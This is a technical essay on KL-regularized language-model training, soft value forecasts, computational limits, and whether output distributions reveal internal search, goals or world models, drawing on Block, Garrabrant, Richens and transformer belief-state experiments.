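Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive this rule from reinforcement learning by treating each token as an action. Their version adds a term for any reward that a single token earns. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, start from the way next-token probabilities multiply to give the probability of a text, and arrive at the same recursion that reinforcement learning uses to compute values. Their derivation therefore gets the forecast of future reward from arithmetic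 on probabilities, without assuming that the model wants reward.

### A choice between two tokens

Suppose the original model begins a reply with A or B, each with probability 0.5. A checker approves 90% of the replies that begin with A and 10% of those that begin with B, so it approves half of all replies. Given approval, the probability that a reply begins with A is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) show more generally, in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, that when the target is the original model conditioned on an event, the correct weight for a partial text is the probability of the event given that text.

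A finite reward has a milder effect. If approval earns a reward of 1 and beta is 1, the soft values after A and B are 0.935 and 0.159, and the probability of A rises only to 0.685. If beta is 0.1, the probability of A rises to 0.900.

The first choice depends only on how A compares with B. If the checker approved 9% and 1% of the replies instead of 90% and 10%, A would still have probability 0.9 after conditioning, even though the original model's overall chance of approval would drop from 50% to 5%. In the next-token rule, `V(s)` is the same for every candidate token, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one, which a language model's output step does anyway. A network can therefore choose the first token correctly without an internal estimate of how likely its reply is to be approved.

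Soft value also differs from average reward. Suppose that after token C the original model has a one in a thousand chance of earning a reward of 10 and otherwise earns 0, while after token D it always earns 1. The average rewards are 0.01 and 1, but with beta at 1 the soft values are 3.14 and 1. If C and D were equally likely under the original model, the posterior would give C a probability of 0.89. A network that estimated rewards by sampling a hundred continuations of C would miss the rare success nine times in ten.

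### Where the forecast can come from

A two-entry lookup table would be enough to choose between A and B, and a learned heuristic might work just as well. For example, if A were a friendly opening and B a curt one, training could have raised the probability of friendly openings without teaching the network to represent the replies that follow them. The network could also simulate a hundred continuations of each token and count the approvals, which would put each estimate within about three percentage points of the true approval rate. With any of these methods, the network would write A about 90% of the time.

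For realistic texts, a network cannot store a separate forecast for every partial text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 partial texts of ten tokens. The network has to compute its forecasts from features that many texts share. The posterior determines what the forecasts should be, but not whether the network gets them from surface features or by working through possible continuations.

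A system can also combine learned forecasts with search. Zhao and colleagues train functions, which they call twists, to estimate from a partial text how well its continuations will score. At run time, a program keeps a set of partial texts and extends each by a token. It then copies those whose forecasts have improved and drops weaker ones. At the last step it replaces the forecasts with the actual scores of the finished texts, so poor forecasts make the method less efficient but don't change the distribution it approaches as the set grows. A network that writes a single reply from stored forecasts has no such correction, so any error in a forecast affects its token probabilities directly.

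Even a system built to simulate continuations may make little use of them. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes models that process sampled continuations before choosing the next token. On several tasks they outperformed ordinary transformers with more weights, but according to the paper, the benefit on some tasks may have come from the extra computation and not from the information in the continuations.

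Any language model can also be described mathematically as if it forecasts what follows. Rafailov and colleagues show that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function (a score for each next token that includes the value of what follows) for some reward. Given any set of next-token scores, we can calculate a reward that would make them optimal. This works even for a table of how often each word follows another, which involves no planning. So being able to read a model's scores as values is not evidence that the network computed them by looking ahead.

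### What filtering would cost

Filtering needs no forecasts because it checks only finished drafts. If the condition has prior probability p, a filter needs 1/p drafts on average to find one that meets it, which gives a rough idea of how much work a network has to replace. Conditioning makes every surviving text 1/p times as probable as before, so the KL divergence from the original model is exactly `-ln p` nats.

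| Prior probability of the event | KL divergence from the original model | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 nats | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 1 million |
| 1 in 485 million | 20 nats | 485 million |

Filtering for a graded reward takes more drafts than the divergence would imply. In the earlier example with three replies, the posterior at beta = 1 is 0.34 nats from the original model, which would correspond to 1.4 drafts, but the filter needs 3.7. It can accept the best reply every time only if it rejects most drafts of the others. Filtering also requires knowing the highest possible reward in advance, which Zhao and colleagues point out is generally hard to find.

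The next-token rule divides the same total change in log-probability among the tokens of a reply. In the A and B example, every approved reply becomes twice as probable, a gain of 0.693 nats. Approved replies that begin with A gain 0.588 nats at the first token and the remaining 0.105 afterwards, as the model avoids the few continuations that the checker would reject. Approved replies that begin with B lose 1.609 nats at the first token and must gain 2.303 afterwards, so a model that has begun with B must change its later token probabilities much more than one that has begun with A.

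The number of nats doesn't reliably indicate how hard the network's task is. Suppose each token in a 100-token text has an 18% chance of breaking some rule, whatever came before, and a program can check each token immediately. Conditioning on a text without violations takes 19.8 nats, and drawing whole texts until one has no violations would take over 400 million drafts on average. Redrawing each offending token immediately gives the same distribution with about 122 token draws on average.

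A problem can also be hard when the divergence is small. Suppose the original model answers a difficult yes-or-no question by guessing each answer with equal probability, and a checker has the right answer. Conditioning on the right answer gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, and a filter that uses the checker needs two drafts on average. A fine-tuned network that answers without the checker must either have stored the answer or work it out.

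### The limits of a single pass

A language model normally produces each token with one forward pass, a run through all its layers. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Thinking into the Future*, note that every token therefore gets the same amount of computation, which may be too little for difficult tokens. One pass cannot generate hundreds of millions of drafts. To do without them, the network must rely on amortized computation, an internal search small enough to fit in its layers, or both. Researchers have looked for such a search in trained networks, but the posterior does not require one.

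Amortized computation means that training has already stored the forecasts in the weights. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* describes converting a model that scores whole texts into one that writes token by token as "compiling system 2 into system 1", meaning turning slow deliberation into quick habit. Blondel and colleagues likewise describe KL-regularized training as distilling a distribution over whole texts into a next-token model. They calculate that the number of steps in an explicit conversion would grow exponentially with the length of the text, so training can only approximate it.

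Blondel and colleagues also bound the error of that approximation. For texts of up to T tokens, the KL divergence from the target is at most 2T times the largest error in any next-token score. If no score is off by more than 0.001, the divergence for replies of up to 1,000 tokens is at most 2 nats. If the errors reach 0.1, the bound rises to 200 nats, which is too loose to be informative. They show that some transformer can make the errors as small as desired, provided its internal width grows with the vocabulary, but training won't necessarily find it. Their experiments used tiny synthetic models, for which they could calculate the target exactly. They acknowledge that each next-token score has a "dual task". It must reflect both the immediate merit of a token and a forecast over all possible futures, computed only from the text so far.

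For some target distributions, the next-token probabilities are too hard for a standard language model to compute. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) observe that these models do only polynomial-time computation for each token, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. They conclude that such models cannot represent distributions whose next-token probabilities take more than polynomial time to compute. More training does not remove this limit unless the size of the stored weights can grow faster than any polynomial as texts get longer.

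Predicting the next token can be hard even when checking a finished answer is easy. Suppose the prompt gives a logical formula such as "x or y, and x or z", the original model assigns true or false to each variable at random, and the checker approves if the formula holds. Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy this formula, and x is true in four of them, so the posterior probability of writing "true" for x is 0.8. Computing this probability requires counting solutions. With 200 variables there are about 1.6 × 10^60 assignments, and nobody knows an efficient way to count the solutions of every formula, although checking any one assignment is still easy.

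The theorem still defines a posterior for these puzzles. If no efficient method exists, as computer scientists believe, no ordinary language model of manageable size can match that posterior on every formula in a single pass per token. A model that searches internally can't either, because search is subject to the same limit on computation as a stored heuristic. But these are worst-case results, and many formulas have a structure that makes them easy. A reward for politeness may need only simple forecasts.

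### Doing the work in writing

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering gets another forward pass for every token it adds. It can draft a solution, check it and start again in text that it later reads back. This can take the model past the limit that Lin and colleagues describe. But it also makes the probability of a given answer hard to calculate, which requires summing over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Blondel and colleagues leave the effect of such reasoning on their results to future work.

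The theorem still applies if x stands for the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose the original model reasons through a yes-or-no question in 10% of its replies and is right in 90% of those. In the rest, it guesses and is right half the time. Conditioning on a correct answer raises the share of replies with reasoning to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%. The rest of the posterior consists of correct guesses.

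A network that can't compute the answer can't be trained to produce only correct guesses. If its accuracy stays at 90% with reasoning and 50% without, the best mixture of replies with and without reasoning under the training objective is very different from the posterior's. At beta = 0.04, the odds of a reply with reasoning rise by a factor of `exp((0.9 - 0.5)/0.04)`, about 22,000, and the best available model reasons in 99.96% of its replies. As with chance in the earlier gamble example, training cannot reproduce the lucky guesses that conditioning selects. When a single pass isn't enough to compute the answer, KL-regularized training can therefore lead away from the target posterior and towards replies that do more of the computation in writing.

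### Evidence of value estimates inside language models

If a network's forecasts take the form of explicit value estimates, its activations should contain information about whether a reply will succeed. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct, and tested them before the model began writing the answer. The probes predicted about as well when their input was cut to fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer, which the paper calls "value neurons".

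These early predictions were only moderately accurate. At the end of the reply, the probes' score stayed mostly above 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues found value neurons in several model families and on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. They also found activations that tracked changes in expected success from one paragraph of reasoning to the next, peaking at unexpected progress and dipping at a logical error.

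To test whether the value neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-weight model that had undergone reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%. In one layer, they also tested factual recall, which hardly changed, although accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 52.8%.

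This is causal evidence that the selected activations matter for reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they matter as estimates of success, because setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carries. Xu and colleagues call the results preliminary. They warn that the selected neurons may overlap with those whose activations are simply very large, and that probes trained on different samples of replies might select different neurons. In one layer, removing neurons chosen by a standard pruning method that ignores reward also cut accuracy by 27 percentage points. The results on factual recall count against a general breakdown of the model, but factual answers are short, and small errors have more opportunity to accumulate in a long solution.

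The probes also measure a different quantity from the one in the next-token rule. Xu and colleagues define value as the current model's expected success, whereas soft value depends on how the original model would continue. In the A and B example, a model that matched the posterior conditioned on approval would always end with an approved reply, so its expected success would be 1 after either token. The chances of approval used to choose the first token would still be 0.9 and 0.1, because they depend on the original model's continuations. Making that choice only requires comparing the tokens, so the network could contain an estimate of overall success that doesn't affect the choice.

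A more direct experiment would change the forecast for one option and leave the rest of the network alone. If the network in the A and B example represented the two forecasts and used them as the rule requires, raising the forecast for B from 0.1 to 0.9 would lower the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.5.

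## Does an output distribution determine the algorithm behind it?

That experiment is needed because a model's output probabilities don't generally determine how it computes them. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level covers what function the system computes and why that function suits its task. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents inputs and outputs, and the steps between them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. Its function is addition, but one register might add decimal digits from right to left while another works in binary, and both print the same total.

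The theorem uses the reward and the KL penalty to derive the probability that each text should have. This target posterior belongs to the computational level. The theorem doesn't describe the mechanism, which is at the algorithmic level.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known argument that behaviour does not determine the procedure behind it is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. After each message from the user, a machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, and types that conversation's next sentence. It replies sensibly to anything the user types, yet Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because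 the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

Block's machine also samples from a posterior. Suppose four listed conversations begin with A, of which three continue with reply B1 and one with B2. The machine gives B1 with probability 0.75. Starting from a uniform distribution over all typable conversations and conditioning on the conversation being sensible and beginning with A gives the same probability. The next-token rule favours openings with many good continuations. The machine follows the equivalent rule for sentences without forecasting anything, because such openings have more entries in its list.

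The obvious objection to Block's memorizing machine is its size. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10^1500 conversations of 100 sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper with the opposing view as its title, "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". Block's reply to the size objection is that he is attacking a definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This defends his thesis fairly, but it helps less with networks that people actually build, where size matters.

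Another critic argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. That dispute is about when to call something intelligent. Whichever side is right, the machine and a person could produce the same replies by different procedures, which is the point that matters here.

Block also considers a definition of intelligence that requires sensible replies without exponential growth in computation. He answers that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on internal processing. He then describes a second machine, which predicts what a person would type by computing the paths of all the particles in that person's body. For longer conversations, it only has to solve the same equations more times. A limit on exponential growth would therefore exclude the lookup table but not the particle simulator, though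 neither works as a person does.

### Every model is a posterior for some reward

The theorem starts with a reward and gives a distribution. We can also run the formula backwards. Take any distribution q that gives probability only to texts the original model could write, choose any positive beta, and define the reward as

```
r(x) = beta * log(q(x) / pi0(x))
```

Then `exp(r(x)/beta)` equals `q(x)/pi0(x)`, and multiplying by `pi0(x)` gives `q(x)`. These probabilities add up to one, so Z is 1 and q is exactly the target posterior for this reward. Where q gives a text zero probability, the reward is minus infinity, which works like the earlier ban on curses. With finite rewards, we can make the target posterior as close to q as we like.

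In the earlier example, the original model gave replies A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose some unknown training changes these probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With beta at 1, rewards of -1.946, -0.693 and 2.079 make the new model an exact posterior. We could calculate such rewards after any training, including training on random labels or deliberate sabotage.

A model can also be a Bayesian posterior of the original model whatever mechanism produces its outputs. Suppose the original model chooses White's first move in chess at random from the 20 legal moves, and a chess engine searches millions of positions and always advances the king's pawn two squares. With beta at 1, the engine's choice is the posterior for a reward of 3.0 on that move and minus infinity on the others. A one-line program that always prints that move is the posterior for the same reward. Knowing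 only that a model is a Bayesian posterior of the original therefore doesn't rule out any mechanism, and rules out only models that write texts to which the original gave zero probability.

Decision theory has a similar problem. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if they were maximizing the expected value of some utility function under some set of beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that we may be able to assign such beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts purely at random, though acting at random requires no knowledge of the world.

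The claim becomes testable when the reward is fixed independently of the outputs, for example by a frozen reward model. With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and beta at 1, only the probabilities 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373 match the posterior.

The claim that a model matches a posterior can be tested even when beta is unknown, because the same beta must fit every pair of replies. For the model with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, comparing replies A and B gives a beta of 0.80, while comparing A and C gives 0.50. This model is therefore not a posterior for those rewards at any beta. If an investigator then adjusted the rewards to make the two values agree, the claim would again be untestable.

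Fixing the reward narrows down the outputs but doesn't determine the procedure that produces them. The earlier filter, a fine-tuned network and a table with three entries can all match the posterior. We could also add a calculation to any of these systems and never use its result. The outputs would stay the same, so no test of outputs could detect the addition.

### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

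These alternatives are logically possible, but most might never arise in practice. In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and warned that both terms still needed definitions. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the agent-theory research group Dovetail, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

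Garrabrant argued that a giant lookup table is not directly a counterexample to the conjecture, because the only way to find a table that behaves like an agent may be to use an agent. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to the observer's attention. Block's machine fits this version because intelligent programmers wrote its list.

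The longer version of Garrabrant's conjecture is harder to refute, but it gives less information about a network's weights. The causal history of a preference-trained model includes the people who wrote the training text, the annotators who compared replies and the developers who chose the reward, so the conjecture could be true of every such model even if none contained goal-directed circuitry.

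In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, the system itself very likely contains a model of the world and a search process. In the discussion that followed, the researcher Alex Flint suggested some possible counterexamples. A virus can steer a large population towards coughing, and a computer program can take over other computers through a security flaw that its author found, though neither plans anything. Adam Jermyn replied that such systems don't steer reliably, because people develop immunity and engineers repair the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another route. Wentworth said he had always meant the steering to be robust in this sense.

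Flint also described a procedure that plans without storing a settled model of the world. It starts with a rough plan and samples several possible models. It scores each model on how well it fits the evidence, adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to better-fitting models, and repeats. Flint claimed that the plan converges to the one an ordinary planner would reach by first working out its beliefs and then searching, though this procedure generally needs more computation.

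This is a good objection to the idea that capable systems must have a separate part that holds their beliefs. It is weaker against the idea that they must search, because the procedure still evaluates a plan and improves it step by step. A network could therefore still plan even if researchers inspecting it found no distinct world model.

### Excluding tables by limiting size

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sketches what a theorem about agent structure would need. Its working definition gives an agent three parts: a world model that it updates on observations, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values used to select among those outcomes. A "policy" is any system that receives observations and returns actions, whether or not it has these parts.

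The proposed argument involves running every policy in every environment of some large class, scoring its performance and discarding the policies that do badly. The question is how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. The environments have to vary, or policies that use simple tricks will also do well. In mazes without loops, for example, a policy that stays against the left wall always finds the exit without planning.

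A lookup table could pass any test of performance alone, so the sketch also limits the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations. If each observation is yes or no, that means about a million rows for sequences of 20 and about 10^30 for sequences of 100. A policy that computes its actions can keep the same short description however long it runs. The limit must still allow at least one policy that is an agent, because no policy performs well if the limit is too tight. Another option is to require robustness, since any finite table fails in a larger class of environments for which it has no rows.

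The project hopes for a result that would give a network's minimum degree of agent structure based on its number of weights, how long it ran and how well it performed. No such result exists. The idea is "still not a conjecture", according to the sketch, because most of the quantities involved, including the degree of agent structure, lack definitions. Under the sketch, some policies might also perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure. Dovetail thinks this could be useful for safety, because developers could then build highly capable systems that aren't agents.

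The size limit applies to language models, since no network could store a separate entry for every partial text. Ruling out the table still leaves many possible mechanisms, from a few learned rules to a full planner. If the reward is for politeness, the training problem may resemble the loop-free maze, where a short rule is enough.

Limits on running time can also make search less practical. A search procedure can be shorter to write down than a table but slower to use. A single pass through a language model may therefore have room for many stored shortcuts but only a shallow search. Any theorem about these networks would have to account for both size and running time, but the sketch limits only size.

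### What a policy reveals about its environment

Richens and colleagues prove a result about the information that capable behaviour must contain. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two possible actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action does in each state. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

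The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 - d) times the best achievable, where d is its maximum failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can estimate the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

```
sqrt( 2 * p * (1 - p) / ((n - 1) * (1 - d)) )
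```

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with probability 0.3, and the robot must return and push it ten times. It succeeds if it first steps left and the door then opens at most r times, or if it first steps right and the door then opens more than r times. When r is 2, stepping right is better, with a 62% chance of success. When r is 3, stepping left is better, at 65%. A perfect agent therefore steps right when r is 2 and left when r is 3. An observer who sees this switch can infer that each push opens the door with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.35.

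The estimate improves with more pushes. A hundred pushes require goals of depth 201, and at a failure rate of 0.1 the formula bounds the error for this door at 0.048. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

Language models sample their outputs, which the original theorem doesn't allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, as long as the failure rate is below one half. At a failure rate of one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two bets every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. For the same door, failure rate and goal depth, the bound on the error rises from 0.048 to 0.074. The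 paper also covers agents that don't see the full state of the world, but the goals must refer to that hidden state. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

### Why a recoverable world model is not yet search or a goal

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. They find the model by analysing the agent's choices from outside, and the analysis doesn't depend on how the agent makes them.

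In Cifuentes's proof, moving at random after the first step achieves the best possible chance of success on these goals, because they have no deadline and a wandering robot will eventually push the door ten times. A robot could therefore pass all eleven tests, with r from 0 to 10, using a table of eleven first steps and a random number generator. The observer would get the same estimate of the door's behaviour from this robot as from one that calculated the odds. Cifuentes notes that adding a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

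Eleven entries may be enough only because the test is so narrow. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that succeeded at all of them could not rely on a table of any practical size. This size argument makes some kind of computation likely. But the proofs don't require competence at all those goals, and neither paper derives a planning process from such competence.

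The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent has a goal of its own, because the experimenter supplies each goal as an input and the agent pursues whichever one it receives. An agent that met every condition might have no lasting objective, or it might have one that these tests don't reveal.

The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary text generation if the state is the text so far. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but text only grows, so a model can never return to an earlier state. Even if the theorem did apply, there would be little to recover about the environment, because choosing a token just adds it to the text. Matching the posterior for one fixed reward also isn't the same as succeeding at many goals, which the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the environment's probabilities can be inferred from even perfect performance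 on goals that concern only the next step. The theorem is more relevant to language models that use tools or control software and can follow many different multi-step instructions.

### Which inferences from behaviour to structure hold

Some results constrain what kind of system could have produced a given set of outputs. For example, the limits on computation that Lin and colleagues describe rule out whole classes of model for sufficiently hard distributions. But none of the proved results shows whether a model searches or has a goal.

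| What an investigator knows about the outputs | Proposed conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes only texts that the original could write | It is a posterior for some reward | Proved, but true of every mechanism |
| They match the posterior for an independently fixed reward | The network uses a particular procedure | Fails, because filters, tables and learned rules can all match |
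| Their next-token probabilities take more than polynomial time to compute | No standard language model of manageable size produced them in one pass per token | Proved |
| The system succeeds at many multi-step goals | Its policy encodes a model of its environment | Proved under the conditions set by Richens and colleagues and by Cifuentes |
| The policy encodes a model of its environment | The system searches or has a goal of its own | Fails, as the robot with eleven table entries shows |
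| A system of limited size steers robustly across varied environments | It contains a world model, a planner and values | Conjectured, without agreed definitions |

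## What do small networks compute when they are trained to a known posterior?

Researchers can train small networks on tasks whose exact posterior they can calculate, then compare both the outputs and the activations with that posterior. This lets them test whether a network's outputs reveal how it computes them. None of the experiments below involves preference training. Their posteriors are distributions over hidden task variables, such as the bias of a coin, rather than distributions over texts updated on reward (these are two of the three senses of "posterior" distinguished earlier). The results therefore show what gradient descent has built when the best possible outputs were Bayesian, but not what preference training builds.

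In most of the experiments, a program draws a hidden task, generates observations from it and trains the network to predict each observation from the earlier ones. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual observation. Averaged over many tasks, this loss is lowest when the network gives the posterior-weighted average prediction described earlier for in-context learning. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove this in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and note that it holds for any network architecture. Like the theorem about KL-regularized training, the result concerns only outputs.

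### Simulating one system with another

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. In each bandit task, the network chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs and learns to collect as much reward as it can over 20 turns.

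The simplest prediction task is to predict the tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is `(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)`. For example, it is 0.6 after the sequence heads, tails, heads. An exact predictor needs to store only the two counts.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal systems on these tasks. To compare their internals, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if a fixed translation turns every state of N into a state of M that produces the same output, and the translation remains correct after both machines receive the same next input. If each machine simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

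Real networks meet these conditions only approximately, so the researchers trained a small neural network to do the translation and tested it on new episodes. They measured how close the translated states came to the other system's actual states, and how much the output changed when a translated state replaced the actual one.

The Bayes-optimal systems simulated the trained networks well on both scores. When the networks simulated the Bayes-optimal systems, the outputs were sometimes wrong. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep redundant detail. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the exact predictor with the same counts but may leave a network in two different states, which training does not reward it for merging. A translation from the predictor's single state cannot produce both.

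This second direction is also a causal intervention, because the researchers placed a translated state inside the trained network and read the resulting output. They set the other components of its state to their average values, which may have caused some of the errors.

The state score means little by itself, because untrained networks often scored about as well as trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights maps almost every input history to a distinct state. A flexible translation can recover the counts from such a state, although the untrained network can't use them to predict anything. Any probe that finds Bayesian quantities in a network's activations has the same problem, so a comparison with an untrained network is essential.

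The optimal player in the bandit tasks keeps a posterior for each lever's payoff. From each posterior it gets the lever's Gittins index, a number that combines the lever's likely payoff with the value of learning more about it, and it pulls the lever with the higher index. This player is exactly Bayesian and also chooses actions for the reward they bring, so evidence that a system is Bayesian is not evidence that it is a predictor rather than an agent. The player doesn't need to search while it plays, because Mikulik and colleagues computed the indices in advance. The simulation test doesn't show whether the trained networks compare long-term values or apply a learned shortcut, because it treats everything between a state and the next output as one step.

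### Belief states inside transformers

A hidden Markov model is a system that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can update a belief state, the posterior probability of each hidden state, after every token.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. If the observer instead sees 1 and then 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. In both cases, the probability that the next token is 1 is 0.5, but the probability that the token after that is 1 is zero in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

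An observer who kept only the next-token probability would therefore lose information needed one step later. An earlier theorem shows that a recurrent network must keep all such distinctions in its state to predict as well as possible. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues consider it much less obvious that the result applies to transformers, and they test this by experiment.

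Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two hidden Markov models. The first has three hidden states, so each exact belief state is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. They fitted a linear map, a form of probe, from the 64 activations at the end of the network to the exact belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but it collapsed when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input. These controls make it unlikely that the fractal came from the fitting rather than from the activations.

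In the second process, two random bits precede a third, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. No single layer contained all 36, but the layers together did. Shai and colleagues found that the network represented distinctions between belief states that it did not need to predict the next token. Distances between its representations of the states closely matched distances between the exact belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (0.31).

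However, a network can match the posterior without representing beliefs in this way. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which predicts the two-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The linear pattern is therefore a finding about what gradient training tends to produce. It doesn't establish a mechanism, because Shai and colleagues did not test whether trained networks use these belief states to carry out Bayesian updates. Their processes also had at most five hidden states and three tokens.

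### How attention constrains the update

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for the belief update itself in single-layer transformers. In such a layer, attention collects information for each position in the text from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part then processes the result at each position separately.

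This structure doesn't suit the usual Bayesian procedure, which works through the tokens in order and applies each one to the belief left by those before it. Attention handles all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues found that it produces an approximate belief of the form

```
P(state) + sum over tokens of [P(state | that token alone) - P(state)]
```

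Each token supplies a correction independently of the others. A simpler case shows why the sum of these corrections can't be the final answer. Suppose a hidden state is A or B with equal probability and never changes, and each token indicates the correct state 80% of the time. One token for A raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. Two such tokens give 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is not a probability, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.941. The sum still shows how many more tokens favoured A than B, so a later step can convert 1.1 into 0.941.

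In the trained transformers, the activations after attention formed a fractal close to the one the formula predicts, and the feed-forward part performed this conversion by stretching and compressing that fractal into the fractal of exact belief states. In one of the models, a token's correction shrank to 55% of its size with each further step into the past, as the hidden Markov model's rate of change implies.

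The theory also predicted that transformers with one attention head would do worse when the hidden state is more likely than chance to change at each step. In such processes, the same token should count as evidence for a given state at one distance from the current position and against it at the next. A single head can't alternate in this way because attention weights can't be negative. One-head transformers did do worse on these processes, while two-head transformers succeeded by having the heads make opposing contributions.

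Successful predictions about the network's weights and failures are much better evidence of mechanism than a probe alone. They show that the network approximates a Bayesian posterior without following the step-by-step procedure that defines it. Piotrowski and colleagues studied only one family of processes. Their formula fitted closely when each hidden state emitted its associated token 20% to 60% of the time, and less well outside that range. They did not have a full mathematical description of the feed-forward conversion.

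### Tasks too large to memorize

Agarwal and colleagues wanted tasks that a network couldn't solve by memorizing answers. In one, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such rules, and each sequence uses a new one. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain unused, and each has a posterior probability of 0.2 of being paired with the next new input. In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and begins with an encoding of that model's probabilities.

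Transformers with about 2.7 million weights came very close to the exact posterior. The average KL divergence was 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the pairing task and 0.0001 nats for the hidden Markov models. Agarwal and colleagues also report a total variation distance of 0.018 for the hidden Markov models, but by Pinsker's inequality, which relates the two measures, that distance implies a KL divergence of at least 0.0006 nats. At least one of the two figures for the hidden Markov models must be wrong, but the match is close either way.

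Most of their other results compare entropies. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For example, a uniform choice among eight options has an entropy of 3 bits. On sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training, the transformer's entropy differed from the exact value by 0.000075 bits on average. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 bits at 50. Because the error grew smoothly past the training length, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the network learned a general update rule.

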